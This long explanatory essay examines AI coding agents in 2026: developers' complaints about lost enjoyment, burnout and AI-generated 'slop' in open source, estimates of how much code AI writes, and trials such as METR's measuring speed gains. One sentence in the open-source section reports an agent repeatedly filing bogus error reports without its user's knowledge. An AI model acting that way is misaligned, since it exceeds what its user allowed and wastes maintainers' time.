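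People on both sides let agents write the code, but they disagree about whether anyone still needs to understand it. Dhanorkar and colleagues heard both views from developers. One approves every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on somebody knowing exactly how the code works. Another would treat the code as a complete black box if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted. A team starting a new program from a careful specification may come close to meeting those conditions. The mall's team can't yet, because the only complete record of what its tests should check is the old code.

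## The case that the change does harm

Some developers think the change does harm even when agents do everything enthusiasts say. Their reasons differ, so a response to one objection seldom answers another. For example, fewer bugs would please a maintainer who has to read other people's AI-written code, but wouldn't help a programmer who misses writing code.

### Losing the enjoyable part

For an article in December 2025, MIT Technology Review interviewed more than 30 developers, executives, analysts and researchers. Slashdot's *Does AI Really Make Coders Faster?* recounts that one developer told the magazine AI tools had weakened his coding instincts. He also disliked working this way, saying, "It's just not fun sitting there with my work being done for me." Researchers can test whether a programmer's skills fade, but whether he enjoys the work is for him to judge.

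A commenter on Slashdot's summary had been building a large app with Claude, though not for a living. They missed having problems to think about and solutions to feel proud of, and said such moments now came only from catching the AI "doing something stupid".

For some developers, reviewing an agent's code is a poor substitute for writing their own. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated content. One developer asked what use it was to save an hour or two of writing code, "which I actually like", only to spend the same time cleaning up AI-generated code. Another said a colleague's bad C code could still contain "pieces of brilliance" that showed a deep understanding of the problem, "but with AI slop there is nothing".

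Baltes and his co-authors searched for that exact phrase in September 2025 and dropped a thread about using AI successfully. Their sample therefore shows what the critics complain about, but not how many developers agree. Surveys give a rough idea of how many do. Adaptavist, a company that sells tools and consulting to software teams, questioned 1,000 developers in five countries. Sugue (2026) reported in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* that 40% of them, and 52% of the women, said AI was making software development less enjoyable.

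Others enjoy their work more than before. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, a survey of people in all kinds of technology jobs (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026), 49% said AI had left them "amplified", able to do more and do it better, and only 5% felt diminished. "Product has become fun again!" wrote one product manager. This may depend partly on occupation, since a product manager can now build a working prototype, while a programmer who liked solving the puzzles has lost that part of the job. But Sanfilippo, who has programmed for decades, also says the work is still fun.

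### Exhaustion

The programmer and blogger Steve Yegge accepts that the tools work well. In his essay "The AI Vampire", which O'Reilly's *burnout and cognitive debt* discusses, he argues that programming with agents all day is fast and fun but leads to burnout because keeping up with them is mentally straining. He recommends no more than four or five hours a day.

One of Segal and Rachitsky's respondents suggested why working with an agent is so tiring: "I used to take rest during repetitive tasks." The agent does the easy work, which leaves the person making one decision after another. The unpredictable results may also make it hard to stop. James Liu, a director of software engineering at the advertising technology company Mediaocean, told MIT Technology Review that some projects go 20 times faster while others fail no matter how long he spends prompting the model. The magazine compared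 this to pulling the lever of a slot machine. *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, a blog.dave.tf post by a developer who has had AI write nearly all of several medium-sized projects, warns that such irregular rewards lead to addiction.

There is some evidence that working hours have grown. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a study of one American technology company by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. After employees adopted AI, they took on more tasks and worked faster and longer, though the company had not required them to use it. Some wrote prompts during lunch and meetings. The analytics company Multitudes examined the work of more than 500 developers and found that they merged 27.2% more pull requests but submitted 19.6% more code outside their normal hours. Some of the extra output probably came from the extra hours, so output per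 hour probably rose by less than 27.2%. Multitudes did not prove that AI caused either change. Its founder, Lauren Peate, said developers described feeling pressure to get more done.

Burnout has also risen. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 55.7% of respondents were at least moderately burned out in 2026, up from 44.7% in 2025. Many things besides AI could explain the increase, including layoffs, which worried 41% of respondents. Asked what they feared from AI in particular, 51% chose having to do more for the same pay, and only 22% chose losing their job to it.

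The O'Reilly article raises a half-serious objection to Yegge's four-hour limit. Most developers spend at most a fifth of their time writing code, or about an hour and a half a day. But developers also use agents for specifications, designs and tests, so they can easily spend more of the day directing agents than they used to spend coding.

### Using AI to satisfy a manager

In the Adaptavist survey, 52% of developers said that, to meet their organisation's expectations, they used AI more often than necessary. Forty-seven percent said their employers judged them on how much they used AI rather than the quality of their work, and 37% worried they could lose their job if they didn't use it.

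Sugue's article begins by claiming that half of developers use AI mainly to show managers that they are adopting it, which is a stronger claim than the 52% figure supports. A developer may run an agent on a few pointless tasks to improve a usage score and still use AI mostly because it helps. The same company's smaller survey in June had more mixed results. According to XPR Media's *83% of developers are vibe coding*, 71% of respondents thought vibe coding made them better at their job, and 71% said it created more coordination work for their team.

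Developers in Baltes and colleagues' sample described the pressure to use AI. One worked for executives who ran parts of the company's code through AI tools and pasted in the output as the answer to every technical problem. Another reported a "huge push" to adopt the AI editor Cursor, followed by a lot of poor code. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, everyone in one group, 12% of respondents, said they resented the pressure to use AI, and this group was the least likely to think it helped them.

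Such pressure makes figures on AI use harder to interpret. If a manager rewards developers for using an agent, their daily use is weak evidence that they find it useful. The pressure may also make developers hostile to the technology itself. Given the choice, 41% of the developers in the October survey would remove AI agents from the workforce, and 33% would remove AI from the world altogether.

### Careless code at work

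Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher, two of the best-known critics of AI-written code, build agents themselves. They made Pi, the harness inside the popular agent OpenClaw, and both use AI for tedious work in their own projects. Mims (2026) interviewed them for the Wall Street Journal in May, in *The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming*. By "vibe slop" they mean software that people have produced by prompting an AI instead of designing and testing it.

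Zechner argued that agents are better at writing new code than at assessing and upgrading old code. A startup can therefore build its first product very quickly, but once the program is large enough, the startup has the same trouble with it as a big company has with its legacy code. He expected many startups that depend on vibe coding to fail, and large companies to discover that too much AI-written code raises their costs. He thought this could take "a couple more months, or maybe even years", which is too vague to test.

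His main example was Claude Code, which he called one of the most broken programs he had ever used. He blamed the use of AI to build it for its flickering screen, excess features and high memory consumption. Catherine Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code, replied that the screen flickered because the team was moving fast and prioritizing new features, and that the team had largely fixed the problem. The two explanations overlap, since agents help the team move so fast. Wu also said that the median user's time in Claude Code had risen from 20 minutes a day to 20 hours a week within a year, so the faults did not drive people away.

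Rohan Varma, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, told Mims that engineers can have Codex check AI-written code, including for security problems. He added that OpenAI still holds human engineers responsible for reviewing code in critical systems that serve millions of people.

Defenders of AI also point out that programmers wrote plenty of bad code without it. Some critics agree. One developer in Baltes and colleagues' sample wrote, "Almost all code ever written is mediocre (or worse)", and thought that models had learned to imitate it without understanding. But bad code now takes less effort to produce. One team of six reviewers received 30 pull requests a day. At another company, a designer built an app with AI, and the freelancer the company hired to repair it deleted more than 90 of its 100 files.

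### Why open-source projects turn code away

In open-source software, anyone can read the code and propose changes, and the maintainers, often volunteers, decide which to accept. Baltes and colleagues describe AI slop in these projects as a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource, here the maintainers' time, because each person gets the whole benefit of using it and bears only a little of the burden.

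Suppose a contributor spends *d* hours on a change, values having it accepted as much as *b* hours of their own time, and has a chance *p* of success. Submitting it is worthwhile for them if *pb* is greater than *d*. The *v* hours a maintainer needs to review it don't affect this decision. If *b* is ten hours and the change takes five hours to write, the contributor needs at least a 50% chance of success. If an agent cuts the five hours to six minutes, a 1% chance is enough. The maintainer spends an average of *v*/*p* hours on reviews for each change that is accepted. If each review takes half an hour, that is one hour when *p* is 50% and 50 hours when *p* is 1%.

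*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for pull requests with a title or label that marked them as slop. It found 1,786. Contributors opened 13 of these in September 2025, 62 in January 2026 and 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42% of the total. The true number must be higher, because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them, but some of the increase may only reflect wider use of the label.

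Most of these submissions were small. The median pull request in Raskin and colleagues' data added 33 lines, whereas OpenChain Project's *Surviving the AI Slopageddon* (2026) compares AI contributions to concrete walls that agents drop on a project, whole modules at a time. Maintainers rarely merged the submissions and typically closed them within three days. Most gave no reason. Those who did sometimes cited a specific problem, such as code that failed to build, and sometimes said only that the code looked like AI's work. Contributors disclosed their use of AI in just 14% of cases, so maintainers often have to guess and may mistake a beginner's clumsy handwritten code for AI's.

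Some projects and hosting sites have restricted contributions. Codeberg, a rival to GitHub, changed its terms of service to ban AI-generated contributions, and GitHub announced new ways for projects to limit submissions from outsiders. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports took up their time without revealing real flaws. Maintainers of the logging library Log4j and the game engine Godot reported similar drains on their time. Zechner banned a programmer whose agent had been repeatedly filing bogus error reports without the programmer's knowledge.

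In the sum above, curl reduced *b*. Some teams in Baltes and colleagues' sample instead reduced *v* by refusing to review pull requests over 500 lines. Others raised *d* by making authors review their own code first or explain it to colleagues in a live walkthrough.

Maintainers with their own AI agents have a reason to refuse outside code even when it is good, because they can get the same change without having to check a stranger's work. A maintainer quoted in *AI Slop Is DDoSing Open Source and Nobody's Stopping It* (2026) saw no point in leaving the writing of code to outsiders now that it has become the easy part.

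Bans justified by poor quality may become harder to defend if quality improves. According to anderegg.ca's *Uptime golf* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, began receiving a flood of legitimate reports after he ended the payments. The reports are good for curl's security, but someone still has to read each one and fix the flaw.

### The Bluesky outages

Bluesky had a series of outages in the spring of 2026. The blogger at anderegg.ca noticed that many users there blamed the outages on vibe coding, a few months after developers on the network had said that AI tools work.

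Bluesky attributed its longest disruption to a different cause, a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a service with so much traffic that it has to limit or reject genuine requests. Jungco (2026), in *Bluesky Outage*, reported that feeds, notifications, threads and search began to fail early on Thursday 16 April and that the disruption lasted into a second day. Bluesky had identified the attack by the first evening, and said it had seen no evidence that anyone had gained access to private data. The blogger attributed another outage that spring to "a bit of an oopsie" and said he had seen worse before language models existed.

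The accusations show how little some users trust AI-written code. They blamed AI before anyone had established the cause, and users this suspicious will probably blame a company's tools for ordinary mistakes too. But the outages are almost no evidence about the quality of Bluesky's code. An attack of this kind could have overwhelmed the service even if its engineers had typed every line by hand.

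The blogger does think that people who use AI uncritically are building up technical debt. He objects to blaming everything on vibe coding, partly because AI can cause outages without writing faulty code. GitHub had also become unreliable, and he suggested this was partly because many new users and agents were building software there and partly because its owner, Microsoft, was putting AI projects first.

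### How the models are made

Some people object to the models' inputs rather than their output. Werdmuller, for example, complained about stolen work. A reader in the Slashdot discussion complained that both AI and Bitcoin use "huge amounts of electricity" and that their inputs are "often corrupt or illegal".

Improving the models would not resolve these objections. A model that made no mistakes would still have been trained on code whose developers had not agreed to it, and heavier use would still take more electricity. Sanfilippo is glad that models learned from his code, but he can speak only for his own work. Developers who share Werdmuller's view can refuse to use the tools at home, but those among the 37% who fear they could lose their job for refusing may not feel free to do so at work.

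## How much code people still write

If the era of writing code by hand is over, hand-written code should be rare in ordinary companies, not only in those that build coding agents. The best evidence from 2026 suggests that agents write a little under half of the code that professional developers produce, and that people write about a quarter without AI. Some well-known companies say AI writes 75% or 90% of their code. Their engineers use agents more than most, but these companies also count AI-written code differently.

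### What companies report

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code. The share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google counts code that AI generates and human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The percentage excludes Google's existing code and doesn't distinguish between lines an engineer planned in detail and lines an engineer only glanced at. By October, Pichai thought the measure was no longer relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead, as Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido*.

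Anthropic's figure is higher. In a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026, the company said Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so this is better evidence than a remark on a podcast. But Anthropic sells Claude, its engineers know it unusually well, and "contributions" could mean lines of code or whole pull requests.

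Other companies' figures aren't directly comparable. *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated*, an article on DevOps.com, reports that Snap put AI's share of its new code at 65%, while Meta wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Meta's target doesn't give AI's share of the whole company's code. If all its engineers produced equal amounts of code and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could meet the target with AI involved in just under half of its code. The payments company Stripe has reported on merged pull requests that contain no human-written code, a strict standard because one typed line disqualifies a pull request.

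### Lines, commits and pull requests

A commit is a set of changes that a developer or an agent saves together, and a pull request contains one or more of them. Suppose the team at an online shop merges four pull requests in a week:

| Pull request | Agent's lines | Typed lines | Agent's commits | Developer's commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New checkout page | 1,710 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sales report | 190 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
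| Tax rule | 0 | 60 | 0 | 4 |
| Login repair | 0 | 30 | 0 | 2 |

The agent wrote 95% of the lines but made only 30% of the commits. Half of the pull requests contain AI-written code, and a quarter of all pull requests contain only AI-written code. The shop could accurately report any of these figures. Counting lines makes the agents' share of the work look larger if they get the long, routine jobs while people make short changes to difficult code. For example, the tax rule may well have taken longer than the checkout page.

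A count of commits gives a much lower number than Google's. The talk *Web Standards and AI-driven development* (Hazaël-Massieux, 2026) put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at 4% in February 2026, or about 135,000 a day. That figure covers only one agent and misses commits made with Claude Code that bear no trace of it. The share had grown from almost nothing in less than a year.

AI's share of the code can also be very different from the share of developers who rely on it. If nine of ten developers each type 100 lines a day and the other merges 8,100 lines a day from agents, AI writes 90% of the team's code, even though only one developer uses it. A high share doesn't prove that anyone types less, either. A developer who has always typed 100 lines a day and now merges another 900 from an agent has gone from 0% to 90% AI-written code while still typing as much as before.

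### What developers report

JetBrains, which makes programming editors and AI coding tools, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). The developers estimated what percentages of their work code from the previous month were fully generated by agents, written with some AI assistance, and written without AI. The averages were about 47%, 38% and 27%. These add up to 112% because developers chose ranges, such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the middle of each range. Scaled to total 100%, the averages are roughly 42%, 34% and 24%.

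Each developer counts equally in these averages, however much code they produce. If heavy users of agents produce more code than other developers, AI's share of all the code is higher than 47%.

Developers also varied widely around these averages. Over half wrote less than 20% of their code without AI, and one in five wrote none that way. But only about 22% had agents generate more than 80% of their code, so the developers who say an agent writes everything are a minority. JetBrains also grouped developers by their overall answers and found that about 23% still wrote most of their code by hand, around three quarters of it on average. About a quarter of senior developers had agents write over 80% of their code, a larger share than among juniors, so those still coding by hand were not mainly older developers refusing to change.

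Web developers gave similar answers in a separate survey, Greif's State of Web Dev AI. *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reports that the AI-generated share of their code rose from 28% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. JetBrains found that agents generated 54–55% of the code of people who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, and the last two are the main languages of the web. In Greif's survey, too, only a minority had handed over nearly everything, with 27% relying on AI for at least 90% of their code, according to CyberMaterial's *Web devs fear AI job displacement*.

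Earlier figures are lower. In an October 2025 survey by Sonar, which sells software for checking code, developers reported that AI accounted for 42% of the code they committed (Sonar, 2026). Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) shows that the question covered code AI had "generated or significantly assisted", so the share AI had written outright must have been smaller. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* (2026) cites an analysis by ShiftMag that put AI-written code at 26.9% of production code between November 2025 and February 2026. Lenz describes this figure as a direct measurement, but Lenz's account is second-hand. If the figure is roughly right, the share rose steeply in the spring, developers overestimate how much of their code AI writes, or both.

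### Use, agents and trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its 2026 survey. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool at work. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) puts the earlier shares at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The question's wording changed in 2026, so the rise from 79% to 83% is only approximate, but most of the people who were going to try AI had evidently done so by 2025.

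The use of agents rose much faster. Stack Overflow found that 31% of respondents used them in 2025, and 59% did in a smaller survey in April 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users in the main 2026 survey worked with coding agents, which would be about 55% of all respondents. Developers who used AI to program mostly used it to generate code in areas they already knew (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on.

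Someone who uses an agent every day may still type a lot of code, perhaps because they don't fully trust AI's output. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trusted the output when they could easily verify it, 16% trusted it for low-risk tasks only, and 12% did not trust it for most tasks. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow concluded that the share of people with some trust in AI had risen from 31% to 87% in a year. Most of that increase may come from the new answer options, since the 87% includes everyone who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks or only when they can easily verify its output.

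### Agents in open-source projects, and AI in firms

Pull request records avoid the problem of people misjudging their own habits. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests that agents produced in 2,361 popular open-source projects between May and July 2025. The median project had only one or two of these pull requests in the three months. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors took part in any of them.

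Even one or two may be too high for a typical popular project, because the data set was built from agents' pull requests and so left out projects that had none. But it also missed code that developers had produced with an agent and submitted without saying so. The 5% figure understates participation among active developers, because Raida counted everyone who had ever committed code to a project, including those who had left. The study is good evidence that a few projects accounted for much of the early use, but it is a poor guide to current use because it predates the November 2025 models that led many developers to stop typing code.

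The US Census Bureau surveys firms rather than developers. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that a quarter of American businesses used AI, including over 60% of those in computing and publishing. Official statistics count software publishers as part of the publishing industry, so this group includes many companies that write software. The figure doesn't show how much code AI writes, because a firm that uses AI only for marketing emails counts the same as one whose engineers no longer write code by hand. A two-person business also counts as much as a large one. Still, up to four in ten firms in computing and publishing did not report using AI for anything.

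### Why many developers still type

Money explains part of the difference. Google's engineers use the company's own models, and Anthropic's use Claude, while other developers depend on what their employers will pay for. Michels and colleagues found that subscriptions to the main coding tools ranged from free to $200 a month in mid-2026, with usage allowances that the strongest models use up. In an extreme case in May, three developers had about a hundred agents reviewing every pull request, bug report and commit for the OpenClaw project. This cost $1.3 million over 30 days, or roughly $14,500 per developer per day. Few employers would pay that, and most coding doesn't require it, but a company that sells AI can let its staff experiment on a much larger scale than a small web agency can.

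A bank or a defence contractor may also forbid its developers to send code to an outside company. Michels and his co-authors point out that such organisations can combine open-source tools with models that run on their own computers. Someone still has to buy the hardware, set up the system and get it approved, and until then the developers may have no agent.

The amount of code people write without AI also depends on the kind of software. Developers who work mainly in C or C++ told JetBrains that they wrote 38% of their code with no AI, compared with 27% for all developers. These languages are common in operating systems, in devices such as car controllers, and in programs that have been in use for decades. Mistakes in such software can be serious, and in a 2025 survey by Huang and colleagues, developers rarely thought agents were suitable for fitting changes into old code.

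In China, Japan and South Korea, 32–35% of developers had agents write over 80% of their code, about twice the share in Europe. Developers in Tokyo and Berlin can buy the same models, so employers' rules, local habits or the way people answer surveys must account for some of the gap. Even among heavy users of Claude Code and Codex, JetBrains classed only about half as people who mostly let agents write their code.

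Some of the others prefer to write code themselves. In Stack Overflow's survey, 22% viewed using AI at work unfavourably. Others work on projects that restrict AI use. Michels and colleagues report that the Rust programming language project has banned "vibecoded" contributions, while the Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted code if contributors label it.

### Who answers the question

Developers on Bluesky choose whether to answer a question about AI tools, so the replies can mislead in either direction. Suppose half of all developers find the tools useful. If those developers are three times as likely as the sceptics to reply, 75% of the replies will be favourable, but if the sceptics are three times as likely to reply, only 25% will be. Readers can't tell from the replies which group was more likely to answer. Many people on Bluesky dislike AI enough to have blamed it for the network's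 outages, which may have discouraged developers who use AI from speaking up. If so, the majority who said the tools worked probably understates how many developers find them useful.

A larger survey doesn't remove this problem. Our World in Data explains in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it. Developers who now ask an agent instead may never see it. The survey had over 49,000 respondents in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), and over a third fewer in 2026. Fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the questions about trust and attitudes. Stack Overflow also warned in its invitation, *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!*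 (2026), that some people in China might have trouble reaching the survey. That matters because agents are especially popular there.

Surveys about AI have the opposite weakness, since people who care about AI are more likely to fill them in. The organisers of State of Web Dev AI acknowledge this, according to beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026). Sonar accepted only people who had used AI at work in the past year. It also recruited partly among its own users, according to its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

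JetBrains took the most care with its sample, setting quotas for each region based on the estimated number of developers there. It then weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its products, so that people from over-represented groups counted for less. Its survey also covers many subjects besides AI, which makes it less likely to attract mainly AI enthusiasts. But JetBrains warned in the *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), which covers the previous year's survey, that its own users might still have been more likely to respond. Weighting also can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how much people like agents.

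### The typical developer in late 2026

Nobody has measured AI's share of the whole industry's code, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) noted in October. The JetBrains survey is the best guide to the typical developer. By the summer of 2026, its median respondent wrote less than 20% of their code without AI.

The largest group in the survey, 47% of developers, had agents write about 40% of their code. They wrote most of the rest themselves with AI assistance, which can mean anything from accepting a suggested line to rewriting a chatbot's answer. These developers still wrote some code by hand, so Dahl's statement that the era of humans writing code is over does not describe their work.

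Developers have probably handed over more of their coding to AI since then, because the models have improved again. The share that web developers reported rose by 26 percentage points in a year. At that pace, the 47% that JetBrains found in early summer would reach nearly 60% by December. The change may be slower for a C++ programmer whose employer forbids outside tools, while many web developers may already have stopped typing code altogether.

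## How much faster developers work with AI

Developers who type less code don't always finish sooner. The best-designed study found that AI made developers slower, but they were using tools from early 2025. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI makes developers roughly 10% to 50% faster over their whole job, with much larger gains on some tasks. Developers often estimate higher gains than these.

### The trial that found a slowdown

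Marcus was referring to a randomised trial by METR when he wrote of programmers who wrongly believed that AI had sped them up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tested the AI tools of February to June 2025 and had 16 developers complete 246 tasks. All 16 regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had done so for an average of five years.

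Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none, and mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they couldn't use any AI, including autocomplete. The finished work went through the project's usual review, and the developers reported their total time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. The average task took two hours, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

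Fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip avoids a problem with many other studies, which count lines of code, commits or pull requests. AI can raise all of those counts without anyone getting more done, because it writes longer code or because developers split their work into smaller pieces. Using real tasks also avoids testing AI on standard exercises that are common in its training data. In one well-known experiment, AI cut the time people needed to write a very basic web server by 56%, but its training data probably included many such servers.

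In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect, they predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

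Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. If the AI had the same chance of completing a whole job, it would save time on average only if describing the job and checking the result took less than 44% of the time needed to do it by hand.

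With AI, the developers also produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Counting lines would therefore have shown a large gain, even though the work took longer.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. This evidence is only suggestive, because 246 tasks are too few to test so many explanations properly.

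The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. This weakens the objection from defenders of AI tools that the developers were too inexperienced. A stronger objection is that developers who relied heavily on AI may have stayed away from a study in which they might have to work without it. Some participants also said that using AI took less effort, so they may have found it worthwhile even if tasks took slightly longer.

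Programmers who have spent five years on one large program are unusually hard for AI to speed up. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were compatible with substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Wellons was working in unfamiliar code, a C++ program he had to learn in his first weeks at a new job. Becker and colleagues also expected better models to speed up even developers like those they had studied.

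### Why the follow-up trial is unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Its 57 participants, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference or even slowed people down a little.

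METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that would gain the most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the study. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR would pay them and let them choose the tasks. One participant from the first trial felt torn about helping again because "I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

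Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A few withheld tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand and 1.8 with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, a speedup of about 3. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the researchers see 16 hours by hand and 14.4 with AI, a speedup of only about 1.1. METR says that refusals and withheld tasks were in the minority, which limits the bias, but the missing tasks in this example are also a minority, only a fifth of the total.

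Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, working by hand would look faster than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished tasks weren't quite the same.

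The new recruits gained less than the other group, even though they came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where Becker and colleagues would have expected AI to help more. The two groups' intervals overlap a good deal, so the difference may be due to chance, or the new recruits may have withheld more of the tasks on which AI would have helped them.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. No obvious redesign would solve the problem. Assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI would prevent developers from withholding individual tasks, but more people would refuse to take part. If the researchers set the tasks themselves, the trial would lose the realism that made the first one valuable. METR is considering shorter, more intensive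 trials, possibly with higher pay.

### How speed and value come apart

People can answer a survey without giving up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much difference AI made to them, and it published the results in May. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Only 87 respondents were software engineers. The largest group was 129 academics and doctoral students.

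To explain the gap, METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. It would have taken far longer by hand, but it isn't very important to the project. Suppose that a developer does something similar in a 40-hour week, and that we measure the value of the work in hours of the developer's ordinary output:

| Work | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Value |
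|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Dashboard | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 60 |

The week's work would have taken 120 hours by hand instead of 40, so the developer can truthfully report a speedup of 3. But without AI, the developer would have spent the 40 hours on ordinary tasks and skipped the dashboard. The value of the week's output has risen from 40 to 60, a factor of 1.5. On the ordinary tasks alone, the speedup is 1.33. All three figures are reasonable measures of how much AI helps, so two developers with the same experience could report different ones.

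The developer was right to build the dashboard, which was worth ten hours of work but not 80. Sanfilippo's testing tool for his side project was a similar case. But it is a mistake to count the 70 hours saved on the dashboard as time freed for other work. METR adds that measures of speed can also understate AI's benefit, if AI lets someone attempt more valuable work that they could not have done at all.

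The survey's figures may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Answers to some questions should have matched but differed slightly. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated a value gain of 1.3 times, but METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time. The two results could both be right, because the trial involved different people and measured time instead of value. However, the trial's participants had also been sure that AI was helping them.

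METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group in the survey. METR's best guess is that its staff knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and adjusted their answers for it. They may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who had claimed a value gain of at least 10 times on two or more of its three measures. Two had published some of their AI-assisted work, and METR was confident that both had overstated its value. Two others described results that didn't fit what METR knew of agents' abilities. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought the agents had increased the speed or quantity of that person's work more than its value. The last two gave too little information to judge. METR did not confirm any of the seven claims, but its check was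 informal, and some valuable work may never be public.

Some evidence suggests that people value the tools highly, whatever the exact gain. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work, so an employee's answer may be a poor measure of what the tools are worth.

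### Merged pull requests at Microsoft

Researchers can use a company's records to measure what developers produced, without asking them to guess or to stop using AI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's adoption of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in the first four months of 2026, measuring output by the number of merged pull requests.

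The researchers estimated how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the agents. Using 15 months of earlier records, they built a statistical model that predicted the adopters' daily output from that of colleagues who never used either agent. They then ran the model for 5 January to 29 April and compared its predictions with the adopters' actual output. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

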